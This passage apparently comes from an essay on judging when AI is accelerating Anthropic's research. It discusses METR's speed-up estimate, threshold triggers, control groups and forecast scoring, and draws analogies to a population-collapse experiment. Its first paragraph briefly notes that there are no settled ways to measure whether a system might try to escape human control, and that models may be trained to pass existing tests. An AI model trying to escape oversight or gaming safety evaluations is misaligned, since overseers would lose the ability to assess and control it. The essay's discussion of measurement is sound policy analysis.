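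Judgement has its own weakness when the evidence is secret. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. Cotra adds that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. That last possibility also counts against fixed rules, since a company can meet a numerical target without becoming safer.

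A fixed threshold with a wide margin could start an outside investigation, and experts could then decide how serious the problem was. Mowshowitz reports that about six weeks before METR's assessment became public, the safety report for Claude Opus 5.5 already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. A threshold of 1.5 would therefore have triggered an investigation by late September, and the private August figures would have triggered one sooner. A threshold that low would cause more false alarms, but an unnecessary investigation does much less harm than an unnecessary halt to research.

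### One company and no controls

Clements and Ozgul could test their index because they knew what had happened in every tube, including 16 dated collapses and ten well-fed controls. METR was assessing only Anthropic, which it could compare only with the company's own past, and hiring, training methods and benchmarks had all changed since then. Other developers are poor controls because they also use AI in their research.

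A proper control group would be researchers who work without AI, but they are getting hard to find. In an experiment on software developers, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. This biases the result. Suppose AI halves the time for half of all tasks and makes no difference to the others. The average speed-up is then 1.33, but if developers hold back half of the tasks that AI would speed up, the measured speed-up is only 1.2.

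Anthropic could avoid part of this problem by staggering access to new models. METR found it useful to know when each model became available to most employees. If the company gave the next internal model to a random half of its research teams a month early, the other half would serve as controls without giving up AI altogether. Repeating this with each new model would provide replicates. The comparison would probably understate the benefit because teams share code and results. It would also measure the teams' output rather than the pace of the whole company.

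In the tubes, a warning was correct if the population then collapsed. For AI, known outcomes like these are the hardest thing to supply. Faster research is not itself the harm that Anthropic's threshold is meant to prevent, and there is no record of a company crossing such a threshold, with or without harm following. No one can yet calculate a true- or false-positive rate.

Forecasts offer a partial substitute, because they can later be checked against what happens. Anthropic gave METR forecasts of a future model's results, and could publish them once that model is out. Lifland and colleagues have already had one forecast tested. Less than three months before METR's report, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. Starting from 4%, evidence ten times as likely with such a speed-up as without it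 would raise the probability only to 29%, and evidence a hundred times as likely would raise it to 81%. To accept METR's estimate, Lifland and colleagues had to treat the report as very strong evidence or conclude that their model was wrong. They did start looking for faults in the model.

They now expect AI systems that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry in September to slow down. If companies heed such warnings and nothing goes wrong, anyone scoring the forecast will be unable to tell whether the alarm was false or the response worked. Clements and Ozgul did not have this problem because they kept cutting the food regardless of the index.
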